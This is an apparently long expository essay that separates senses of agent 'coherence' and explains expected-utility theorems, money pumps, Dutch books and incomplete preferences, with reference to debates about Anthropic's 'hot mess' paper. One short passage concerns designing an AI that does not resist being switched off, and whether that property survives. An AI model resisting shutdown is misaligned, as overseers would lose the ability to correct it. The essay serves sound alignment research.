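# Kinds of coherence in agents, and which of them grow with capability

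## Eight properties that are called coherence

An agent is anything that acts to bring something about, such as a person, a dog, a company, or a computer program that books flights. Economists who call an agent coherent usually mean that its choices do not contradict one another. Philosophers of probability mean that its beliefs do not contradict one another, and engineers who build AI agents often mean only that the program is still working on the right job after several hours. The word is important in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. One long-standing worry is that a sufficiently capable system will pursue some goal single-mindedly, and critics answer that capable things tend to be messy. Both sides talk about "coherence", but they often mean different properties.

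In February 2026, people on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, were arguing over a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. The paper built on a 2023 survey whose respondents had judged smarter entities to be less coherent. One commenter agreed with most of those judgements and said that Google, for example, is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, even though it can do more. (The commenter was probably Kaarel, whose essay *An Advent of Thought* the comment cites.) Yet a company that keeps thousands of people working on joint projects must, in some sense, be coherent in ways that ten people never had to be. Both judgements can be true if they are about different properties.

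Capability here means the range and difficulty of the tasks an agent can carry out. Nobody can measure it directly, so every study uses a stand-in. For a company, it might be headcount. For language models, the programs behind chatbots that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, researchers often use the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. They also use model scale, the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The Gemma 3 family, for example, comes in sizes of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and RobertM (2026) followed the results from the smallest to the largest in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the post that set off much of the LessWrong argument. Within a family, the larger model usually does better, but a small recent model can beat a large old one from another family, so scale and benchmark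 score can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Choices, beliefs and words

An agent has preference coherence when its choices obey certain consistency axioms. The best known is transitivity, which says that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose a diner prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta, and pasta to soup. She starts with soup and pays a penny to swap it for pasta, another to swap the pasta for salad, and a third to swap the salad for soup. She is back to her original soup but has lost three pennies. A series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off overall is called a money pump.

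No utility function can represent the diner's choices. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, such that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number. (Where the options are gambles, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected number, meaning the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities.) Her choices would require

u(soup) > u(salad) > u(pasta) > u(soup),

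and no number is greater than itself. A group can get into the same circle when none of its members is in one. Suppose three managers rank three projects as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each ranking is perfectly orderly, but by majority vote A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, two to one every time.

To measure preference coherence, an experimenter can offer an agent many pairs of options and count how often its preferences run in a circle, or fit a utility function to some of the choices and see how well it predicts the rest. But Katja Grace argues, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can make sense of it that way, since coherence depends on which preferences and beliefs the agent really has. An observer could say, for instance, that the diner who paid threepence for three swaps simply likes variety.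 Her trades alone don't settle whether that is true.

Preference coherence is also narrower than the general competence that people sometimes expect to come with it. Kaarel said in an earlier exchange that competent entities very commonly resist attempts on their lives, try to become smarter and want resources, but that it seems a very different question whether they also come to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard axioms for choice among gambles.

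Probabilistic coherence, the corresponding property of beliefs, requires an agent's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 70 per cent chance and a dry day a 50 per cent chance violates these laws, because the two cover every case and should add up to 100 per cent. A less obvious violation is to think "rain and strong wind" more likely than "rain", even though every day with both is a day with rain. The test is to ask for probabilities of logically related events and record how far the answers depart from the sums and inequalities that the laws require. An agent can pass this test with inaccurate beliefs, such as a 95 per cent chance of snow in Cairo in July and a 5 per cent chance of no snow.

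Say-do agreement is the match between the preferences or values an agent states and those it acts on. The usual human example is a gym member who tells friends that fitness comes before everything and pays the fee every month, but has not been since February. A company fails in the same way when its published values put quality first but its managers pay bonuses for speed. To measure say-do agreement, an experimenter asks the agent what it prefers, watches what it chooses when something is at stake, and records how often the two match. Both steps are needed because the gym member's choices may be consistent with each other, as may his statements, so a study that looked at only one of them would find nothing wrong.

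### One goal, and the same goal tomorrow

Goal-directedness is the degree to which one fairly simple goal predicts what an agent does. A thermostat is highly goal-directed, because someone who knows its target is 20 degrees can predict nearly everything it will do. A man who spends Saturday half-mending a bicycle, pricing flights he has no plan to take, and weeding a third of the garden shows little goal-directedness that day. Goal-directedness could be measured by inferring a goal from part of an agent's behaviour, using it to predict the rest, and penalising goals that take a long description.

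The penalty reflects the words "fairly simple". Without them, any behavior would qualify, since an observer can always describe a goal complicated enough to fit the bicycle, the flights and the weeds. The observer has to choose how simple the goal must be, and two observers who choose differently can disagree about the same agent even if they agree on everything it did.

Goal stability means pursuing the same goals at different times and in different contexts. A project leader lacks it if she argues for caution whenever the safety officer is in the room and for speed whenever the head of sales is. She may be highly goal-directed in each meeting, with every remark predictable from her aim at that moment, but her aim changes between meetings. To measure goal stability, one would give an agent the same underlying choice on different days, in different wordings and in front of different audiences,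 and check whether the inferred goal stays the same.

Low goal stability isn't necessarily a defect. The commenter who made the Google remark doubted that capable agents become ever better at pursuing any one grand goal, because people get better at whatever they are doing but also take up completely new projects that need not fit well with the old ones. Another commenter added that learning agents partly work out what they value as they go along. Such an agent will score lower on a measure of goal stability when it changes its mind, whether it changed because it learned something or because a different person walked into the room. Distinguishing these causes requires someone to look at the individual cases.

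### The same answer twice, and one task for many hours

Cross-sample consistency means giving the same result when the same task is run again. A help line that gives three different answers to the same question lacks it. This property is awkward to study in people, because they remember the last time, but easy to study in language models. An experimenter can put the same question to a hundred fresh copies of a model and count how often the answers agree. The answers can differ because models usually pick their words partly at random.

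The Anthropic paper studied a related property, which it called incoherence, and that name caused much of the dispute on LessWrong. The paper introduced incoherence as unpredictable, self-undermining behaviour that serves no consistent objective, but it measured the share of a model's total error that comes from variance (the scatter between runs) rather than bias (a consistent lean in one direction). This measure, error-incoherence for short, concerns only how the errors divide between variance and bias, whereas the property in the list above covers all of an agent's results, right and wrong.

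RobertM objected that the technical sense has little to do with the ordinary one, and gave two cases. A model whose error has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is rarely wrong by much, but it counts as extremely incoherent because variance makes up over 99 per cent of its error. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, and RobertM added that a rock would too. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the paper, accepted the case of the broken model but said the measure is undefined for a rock without a training objective to compare its results against. He also said the team had revised its blog post to state throughout that the measure is of variance's relative contribution to error, not of the total error or of how consistent a model's successful runs are.

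I think the broken model is the more useful of RobertM's cases for keeping the properties apart, because it applies equally well to cross-sample consistency, where an agent can get a perfect score and still be useless.

As examples of the opposite case, another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to randomise, and that a language model that always wrote the same story would be little help to a novelist.

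One of the paper's researchers conceded in the thread that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The same researcher named two related properties that the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript resemble one another. Even the narrower label may be too broad, since another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the paper's single number combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

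Long-horizon coherence means keeping many successive steps directed at one task until it is done. A home renovator fails at it if they strip the kitchen, move on to the bathroom tiles, and a year later have finished neither room, even if they did each separate job competently. The natural measure is the longest task an agent can finish at a fixed success rate, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Repeating a short task a hundred times doesn't measure this, because the difficulty lies between the steps, where the agent has to remember what the work is for, notice that step 12 has spoiled step 3, and go back.

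### Parts that work well together

The remaining property is the one that the Google remark was about. Integration is how well an agent's parts work together, compared with what the same parts could do after a slight rearrangement. The commenter picked it out with four questions, which in paraphrase are these:

- How far are the parts out of step with one another, as a percentage of how well in step they could be?
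- How much value does the agent forgo compared with using the same parts differently, and are there many small rearrangements that would help?
- How many opportunities for arbitrage are there between its activities?
- How far does it make sense to see all the parts as working toward the same purpose?

Arbitrage is profit from a difference in price between two places. Inside a company, for example, one department might scrap laptops in the same month that another buys new ones. Moving the old laptops to the second department would make the company richer without adding any resources. To measure integration, an investigator would look for such moves, estimate how much the best of them would gain, and compare that gain with what the company already produces.

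The question about a common purpose seems to belong elsewhere, because it concerns something much closer to goal-directedness. An agent can do well on the other three questions and badly on this one. A well-run household, for example, may waste almost nothing while having a dozen unrelated purposes. The commenter later acknowledged that the list might have added more notions to the mixture. Another participant found a similar mixture in the 2023 survey, whose wording covered both pursuit of a consistent set of goals and self-undermining behaviour. That participant observed that an agent with very convoluted values could still be highly coherent in the sense of not working against itself.

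The commenter's own examples show how an agent can become more capable and less integrated at once. A student who learns the definitions and theorems in a mathematics textbook superficially can now solve the problems in the book. But she does not see how the new theorems relate to others she knows, could not prove them, and would not recognise most of the places where they are useful. She knows more mathematics, but a smaller fraction of it is connected. Similarly, an infant has perhaps five possible actions and coordinates them rather well to get fed when hungry and sleep when tired. An adult can do vastly more, but also leaves far more undone that the same abilities, better coordinated, could achieve.

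A reply in the thread distinguished parts that fail to help each other from parts that undo each other's work. The student's new theorem does no harm to what she already knew, but it doesn't help as much as it could. When someone keeps making and abandoning the same resolution, though the record plainly shows that it won't last, the parts are the person's successive selves, and each undoes the work of another. Similarly, two teams in a company might never have heard of each other, or they might each revert the other's changes. The second problem is more serious, although both would show up as low integration.

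The commenter proposed two terms to separate this property from one that large organisations obviously do have more of. "Relative coherence" is how well an agent is arranged compared with what small rearrangements could achieve, which is the same thing as integration. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to put many things together at all. Suppose a firm of eight people produces 9 units of value, where the best small rearrangement of the same people would produce 10. It grows into a company that produces 50,000 units, where the best small rearrangement would produce 100,000. Its relative coherence has dropped from 90 to 50 per cent, but its absolute coherence has risen enormously, since eight people could not have combined their work into 50,000 units under any arrangement.

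That explains most of the Google puzzle, but it leaves two difficulties. First, the figure for relative coherence depends on what counts as a small rearrangement. Moving one engineer to another team surely counts, but merging two divisions might not. The more rearrangements we allow, the larger the unrealised value and the less coherent the agent looks. A big company has more possible rearrangements of every size, so a careless definition could guarantee that it scores worse. Second, absolute coherence, the ability to put many things together, is so close to capability that "absolute coherence grows with capability" may be true by definition, so this report does not list it as a ninth property. The part of it that can be tested separately is mostly long-horizon coherence.

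### The call to separate the notions

The same commenter said a monograph untangling all this would be valuable, and sketched its contents. It would list properties that could be called coherence, give them good names, and show which are equivalent, which are merely correlated and which are independent. It would then show which of them rise or fall with capability, in general and in practice, and which can do either depending on how the agent learned or developed. Finally, it would explain how each bears on the risks from AI. Until then, the commenter advised writers to avoid the word "coherence" when they mean something more specific, such as the ability to break a problem into parts, relentlessness, or the habit of resolving inconsistencies in one's own views.

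The reply was friendly but discouraging. Its author wanted the investigation but doubted that it would fill a monograph, for two reasons. First, confusion about coherence is bound up with confusion about neighbouring concepts, so nobody can clear it up in isolation. Second, the more precise notions that replace coherence will probably not be closely related, which removes the reason for treating them in one book. The author was also less hopeful about the questions on capability, because "capability" may itself need to be broken down before they can be answered.

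The definitions give some support to the reply's second reason. Preference coherence concerns choices, probabilistic coherence concerns beliefs, cross-sample consistency compares separate runs, and long-horizon coherence concerns behavior within a single run. Nothing in the definitions obviously requires the four properties to change together. Their shared name is not evidence of a link, though there may be links that proofs or experiments would have to find.

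An exchange in the thread illustrates the warning about capability. One participant found the Anthropic paper's premise that agents become less coherent as they become more capable ridiculous, because the AI industry is eager to improve on the benchmark of METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. The participant meant long-horizon coherence, but the paper was about the make-up of errors. When pressed on the difference, the participant granted that a developer could in principle improve a system on every kind of problem except breaking new problems into ones it can already solve. Such a system would outdo most people at most tasks and still be hopeless at long, unfamiliar work. But the participant considered this moot because the industry wants the kind of intelligence that is equivalent to long-term coherence.

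Capability perhaps includes long-horizon coherence. If so, the two rise together by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. But if capability is measured with a benchmark of short questions, finding out whether long-horizon coherence rises with it requires testing.

A claim that coherence rises or falls with capability is incomplete until its author defines both terms. One example is the claim that "Google became less coherent as it became more capable". If coherence means integration and capability is measured by headcount, the claim is that small rearrangements would now yield proportionally larger gains than they would have at the start. That is plausible, but nobody in the thread had measured it. If coherence means long-horizon coherence, the claim is very likely false, because ten people can hardly sustain a project that needs the steady work of thousands for a decade.

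## Theorems on consistent preferences and beliefs

Preference coherence and probabilistic coherence have a well-developed mathematical theory. The idea that a capable machine will be coherent comes mainly from this theory, because some of its results connect inconsistency with avoidable losses. Most of the dispute over how far this connection holds is about what each theorem assumes.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

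The theory is about lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, for example a 30 per cent chance of a bicycle and a 70 per cent chance of nothing. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too, with a probability of 1. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what follows if an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy a short list of axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the list as follows:

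- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z, provided that the chance of getting Z is the same in both.
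- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for sure, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse.

Continuity is the least familiar of these. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates it with someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who won't accept any risk of death for the extra bar. This person violates continuity because no gamble between two bars and death, however good the odds, beats one bar for sure. Many people would call this preference sensible.

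The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁, and so on.

We derive the utilities from the agent's preferences among gambles. Suppose Ana prefers a week in Rome to a week in Leeds, and a week in Leeds to staying at home. We can set u(Rome) = 1 and u(home) = 0. The axioms guarantee that for some probability p, she is indifferent between Leeds for sure and a gamble that gives her Rome with probability p and home otherwise. If p is 70 per cent, u(Leeds) = 0.7. Suppose we now offer her a coin flip between Leeds and home. By independence, she can replace Leeds with its equivalent gamble, so the coin flip is worth as much to her as a 35 per cent chance of Rome. She must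 therefore prefer a 40 per cent chance of Rome to the coin flip. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding a million to each would not change her choices.

The theorem holds in both directions, so an agent that violates even one axiom has no such utility function. But the theorem doesn't give Ana a reason to obey the axioms. Philosophers and economists have mostly used money pumps to argue that agents should obey them.

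### Money pumps

The diner who paid three pennies to get back her own soup had cyclic preferences. Gustafsson gives a more expensive example, set in 1955, in which a dean offers a candidate three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B, and B to C, because each time the better title is worth the slightly lower salary. But she prefers C to A because C pays $1,000 more. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She has then lost $60 and holds the contract she started with, so the dean can repeat the same trades.

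This works only if the candidate doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance. She can predict that if she swaps C for B, she will also accept the last offer and end up with A, $60 poorer. She prefers C to that, so she keeps C. She has made an ordinary purchase, paying $20 for a contract she likes better than her original one.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that looking ahead doesn't help. The dean announces the whole sequence at the start:

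1. The candidate can pay $20 now and keep A, with no further offers.
2. If she declines, the dean will offer her B in exchange for A, free of charge.
3. If she declines that too, he will offer her C in exchange for A, also free. If she declines again, she keeps A and pays nothing.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C, since she prefers it to A. Declining B would therefore get her C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between B and A less $20. As long as she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays. She could have kept A without paying by declining all three offers, but she knows that she wouldn't. Gustafsson shows that a longer sequence of the same kind can extract more than a million dollars, if her preferences stay the same as she gets poorer.

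The argument needs an assumption that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability: what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still open, not on those the agent has already passed up. The debate about incomplete preferences depends on this assumption, though it looks harmless here.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is the counterpart for beliefs. It is a set of bets that the agent considers fair individually but that together lose it money whatever happens. Suppose Ben gives rain tomorrow a 60 per cent chance and a dry day a 50 per cent chance, which add up to 110 per cent. He considers 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells him both, he pays £1.10 and gets back £1 whether or not it rains, so he loses 10p.

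| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ben pays for the two tickets | −£1.10 | −£1.10 |
| Ben collects on the winning ticket | +£1.00 | +£1.00 |
| Result | −£0.10 | −£0.10 |

If his probabilities added up to 0.9 instead, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from him for 90p and collect £1, so he can avoid a sure loss only if his probabilities add up to exactly 1.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) shows that the same method yields the rule for conditional probability. Suppose a trader will buy or sell three kinds of ticket at prices she sets. The first pays $1 if it rains, and she prices it at 60 cents. The second pays $1 if the match is off when it rains, with the price refunded if it stays dry, and she prices it at 70 cents. These prices imply that the chance of rain and no match is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but she prices the third ticket, which pays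 $1 if both happen, at only 20 cents. Someone who sells her ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third from her gains $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the match goes ahead.

Real bookmakers don't buy and sell bets at the same price, and Yudkowsky grants that doing so would be unwise, since a customer who wants to bet may know something the bookmaker doesn't. He regards the bets as shorthand for an argument that assumes only a preference for more apples over fewer. Ben's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1.1, so someone who held them would value 0.95 apples if it rains plus 0.95 if it doesn't at 1.1 × 0.95, or about 1.05 apples. That person would trade one apple for this deal and end up with 0.95 apples whether or not it rained.

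As Thornley states the Dutch book result, someone can draw an agent into a guaranteed net loss if and only if its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. The "only if" half means that an agent whose beliefs obey those laws can't be drawn into such a loss, however inaccurate the beliefs are.

### The case that sure loss forces the axioms

Yudkowsky's essay is an influential statement of the view that avoiding losses like these leads to expected utility in general. Its central notion is the dominated strategy, a way of acting that does worse than another available one by the agent's own standards, whether or not a swindler is involved. He imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, but turns down $10,000 of nurse training that would save a hundred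 patients, he could save more people by moving the money. To avoid missing such improvements, he must spend as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he has no price in mind, apart from complications with options too big for his budget.

For choice under uncertainty, Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais paradox, a famous experiment on gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both. If u($0) = 0, the preferences require

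u($1m) > 0.9 u($5m) and 0.45 u($5m) > 0.5 u($1m),

and doubling the second inequality gives 0.9 u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first. The pair of preferences violates independence, because the long-shot gambles are just the original gambles with a coin flip in front of them.

Yudkowsky uses a switch to show how these preferences can lose money. A coin is flipped, and the player gets nothing unless it lands tails. On tails, position A gives $1 million for certain, and position B gives a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A. Before the flip, the player prefers B and pays a penny to move the switch there. After the coin lands tails, the player prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back.

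A player who looked ahead would keep the pennies, as the professor did. But Gustafsson has a money pump that works on this player too. The switch starts at B, and before the flip someone offers to lock it there for a penny. The player knows they would move it to A after tails, but for now they prefer B. So they pay for the lock, although they could have left the switch alone for free.

Yudkowsky's arguments all lead him to conclude that an agent we never see defeating its own purposes will look to us as if it maximises expected utility, and that this should hold for a sufficiently advanced AI. But in a footnote he describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and he names the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility.

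Thornley went through the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited, Wald's included. He found none showing that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to choose dominated strategies. Each of them has a gap somewhere:

| Result | What it assumes | What follows | Any link to sure loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | The four axioms, with probabilities given | The agent maximises expected utility | No |
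| Savage | A similar list of axioms, with no probabilities given | The agent maximises expected utility for some probabilities | No |
| Cox | Axioms about degrees of belief | Beliefs correspond to probabilities | No |
| Dutch books | The agent bets at its degrees of belief | Unlawful beliefs allow a sure loss | Yes, for beliefs only |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences | An undominated policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities | Yes, for agents that already satisfy the assumptions |

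Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a coherence theorem. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on Arbital, the site for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, also applies the name to results that only map consistent decisions or beliefs onto a mathematical structure, which would include the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. But the broader definition doesn't help the argument about AI, which has to show that an agent that avoids dominated strategies satisfies all four axioms. Its defenders rely on money-pump arguments for that step, and those rest on assumptions about rational choice that someone can deny. Thornley denies one of the assumptions in the money-pump argument for completeness.

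### Options that an agent cannot compare

Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference between options. One is indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer either pot if an eleventh bill is added to it. The other is a preferential gap, which can persist when one option is improved. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when a dollar bill is added to the egg. Completeness rules out preferential gaps. An agent with such a gap still has to do something when faced with the two options, so having to act doesn't imply having complete preferences.

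A+ is the egg with the dollar, A is the egg alone, and B is the album. The owner prefers A+ to A but can't compare B with either. She starts with A+. A dealer offers her B for A+, and then A for B. She may accept both trades, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B or B to A. If she does, she ends up with the egg alone, having given up the dollar for nothing.

However, her preferences never required her to trade. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss, under which an agent never chooses an option that it considers worse than one it turned down earlier. After trading A+ for B, the owner may keep B, but she may not take A. Keeping B is no loss by her own standards, because she never preferred A to B.

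If an agent has foresight and transitive strict preferences, the rule never forces her to act against a preference and only breaks ties. Suppose she has turned down X, now faces Y and Z, and prefers Y to Z. The rule would push her towards Z only if Y were worse than X. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, so both options would be worse than the one she gave up. If she had known the offers in advance and looked ahead, she would never have given up X.

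Gustafsson agrees that the simple egg pump fails, because the dealer may end up with nothing more than a fair swap. He has a stronger one. The owner starts with the egg and learns that four offers are coming, each made only if she declines the one before:

1. Keep the egg for $1, with no further offers.
2. Keep the egg for $2, with no further offers.
3. Take the album in exchange for the egg, free.
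4. Take the album in exchange for the egg, for $1. If she declines, she keeps the egg free.

Suppose that sums this small don't settle the comparison between the egg and the album. She might then accept or decline the last offer. If she declines the free album, she risks ending up with the album less $1 and can't get anything she prefers to the album, so she would take it as a precaution. The $2 offer is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and she might choose either. So if she declines the $1 offer, she risks paying $2 and can't get anything she prefers to the egg less $1. She therefore pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg for nothing by declining every offer.

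Thornley's rule blocks this money pump too. Once the owner has declined to pay $1 for the egg, the rule forbids her to pay $2 for it, and once she has declined the free album, it forbids her to buy the album. Since those outcomes are ruled out, she has no reason to pay as a precaution against them. But the rule makes her choices depend on what she has already passed up, which violates decision-tree separability. Gustafsson holds that only the options still open should matter to her, and he rejects the reply that an agent may avoid the pump by sticking to a plan.

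Gustafsson and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI depends on what advanced systems will do. An engineer could build a machine that remembers what it has turned down, whether or not this is rational, and the machine would keep its dollar.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and for the theorem's version of independence both assume completeness, so they fail if completeness does. His arguments against cycles like the professor's and against pairs of preferences like Allais's don't assume it. An agent with gaps in its preferences therefore still has reason to avoid cycles.

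John Wentworth once described an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other, and he said that nothing was wrong with it. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdrew this and argued that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replied with proofs to the contrary. Petersen's agent lists the plans it finds acceptable now and rules out any that was strictly dominated at an earlier point by another plan on the list. The egg owner, for example, would rule out "swap for the album, then swap back without the dollar" because "keep the egg and the dollar" beats it.

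Petersen proves that an agent with this rule never ends up with a dominated plan, even under uncertainty, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Petersen also proves that, for agents that reason backwards from later choices, a similar rule without the memory of earlier options does not guarantee that they avoid dominated plans.

The remaining worry is that the rule might in effect complete the agent's preferences. After swapping A+ for B, the agent will refuse A every time, and an observer who saw only those refusals would conclude that it prefers B to A. Petersen replies that we should look at which plans were permissible at the start. A mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but it could just as well have walked towards the water. For agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, Petersen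 proves that the preferences never become more complete unless new options appear, and that the number of mutually incomparable options then limits how much more complete they can become.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this merely moves all the filling-in to the first moment, when the agent picks its plan. The objection matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. An agent that settles everything in its opening plan might lose the gap that the design relies on. The objection doesn't affect the narrower result that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid every sure loss.

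### Whether an advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Even if someone proved that every violation of the axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss, predicting an AI's behaviour would also require showing that the AI avoids such losses and that we learn something useful from knowing it maximises expected utility. The philosopher Adam Bales examined the whole argument in a working paper, *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, and concluded, according to Riley Harris's summary, that all three claims are false.

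The trouble with the link between exploitation and the axioms is clearest for continuity. Even Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for it. The person who won't risk death for a candy bar will pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of death, however tiny. That might be a poor bargain, but it isn't a sure loss, because the payment buys some safety.

A system with inconsistent preferences loses nothing to a money pump unless someone makes it the right offers in the right order. The claim that advanced systems will avoid exploitation is still appealing, because developers work hard to make systems competent and a system that pays to go in circles is incompetent. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) adds that, to correct an inconsistency, an agent would have to detect it and be able to change its own preferences. The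 theorems do not establish whether agents become more likely to do this as their capability grows.

### Value estimates that fit across steps

Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, also proposes a simpler notion of coherence, which needs neither a swindler nor a complete ranking of lotteries. It begins with a cache, a store of results that a program keeps to avoid working them out again. Wentworth calls a cache coherent when every small group of entries satisfies the relation that it should. In a cache of the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), for example, each number from the third on should be the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, the cache is incoherent, and we can tell without looking at the other entries.

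He then applies this to an agent's estimates of value. In his example a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it, with a choice of four operations each turn. Only the final number scores. The value of a number at a given turn is the best final score that the player can reach from there. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. So if the values of those numbers at turn 6 are 40, 55, 31 and 62, the value of 23 at turn 5 must be 62. In general,

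V(s, t) = the largest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step,

and at the end V equals the utility of the final state. This is a simple case of the Bellman equation, a standard tool for planning and for training AI systems. If it holds throughout, the player can simply move to the most valuable reachable number each turn and will get the best possible final score.

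The same equation relates the estimates at neighbouring steps whatever the final scores are, so an observer can check an agent's estimates against one another without knowing its final goal. Wentworth says that if the estimates fail this test, the agent doesn't maximise any utility function over final states. That is slightly too strong as a claim about behaviour. Doubling all the positive estimates for turn 6 and leaving the rest unchanged would break the equation, but every option would keep its rank and the player would make the same moves.

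His version for policies avoids this problem because it depends only on what the agent does. Suppose an agent always trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If these are strict preferences, no set of values for the next step fits them, for the same reason that no utility function fits the diner's choices. If ties are allowed, values fit only when the three foods are equally valuable, and with enough such circles everything has the same value.

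The restriction to final states is essential. If utility can depend on the whole history, any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that ranks what the agent did above everything else. A commenter also pointed out that every fixed policy passes the test in a world where the agent can never return to an earlier state and only one path connects any two states. Wentworth left out probability and approximation, so his argument doesn't establish how far an agent with slightly inconsistent estimates falls short. He expects the result to weaken only gradually, but hasn't shown that it does.

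These results prove that, given certain offers and certain assumptions about how the agent chooses, particular inconsistencies lead to a sure loss or rule out the best final outcome. None of the results is about capability, and they don't establish whether an agent with consistent preferences must be goal-directed. An agent that turned down every trade and every bet could not be exploited through them, but it might be able to do almost nothing.

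## Which properties imply which others

Arguments about AI depend heavily on whether an agent with consistent preferences must also pursue a goal. If it must, researchers can use results about consistent choice to predict what capable machines will do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online essay that consistent preferences alone do not imply that an agent pursues a goal. Katja Grace replied that making an agent more consistent still tends to make it more goal-directed.

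### Consistent preferences without a goal

Shah's argument rests on a simple construction. Suppose an observer knows what an agent would do after every possible history, where a history is the complete record of everything that has happened so far. The observer can then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other way of acting scores less, so the agent maximises U whatever it does. Shah's example is a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. U gives full marks to exactly those twitches. (If the robot could gain extra steps by departing from its pattern once, U must also be 0 at every step after the first departure.)

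The diner with the circular tastes shows why the axioms don't prevent this. No utility function fitted her choices because soup had to be worth more than itself. But if outcomes are whole histories, the soup she started with and the soup she held after three swaps are different outcomes, so they can have different utilities without contradiction. AI Impacts gives a more ordinary example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't pumped her for money, because she wanted the trip.

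In a world without chance, nothing an agent actually does can break the axioms, though its hypothetical choices among gambles can, as the Allais preferences do. The twitching robot pursues no fairly simple goal, so preference coherence does not imply goal-directedness. Shah allows that machines may have goals, but he argues that the reason to expect goals has to come from facts about how people build machines, not from the axioms.

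*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, another reply to Shah, calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection. Grace's reply tries to explain that connection in more detail. She accepts that the axioms exclude no behaviour, but thinks what matters is how probable each kind of behaviour is. Because she judges coherence by an agent's real preferences, she counts a robot with conflicting preferences as incoherent even if the observer's U fits its behaviour.

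She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

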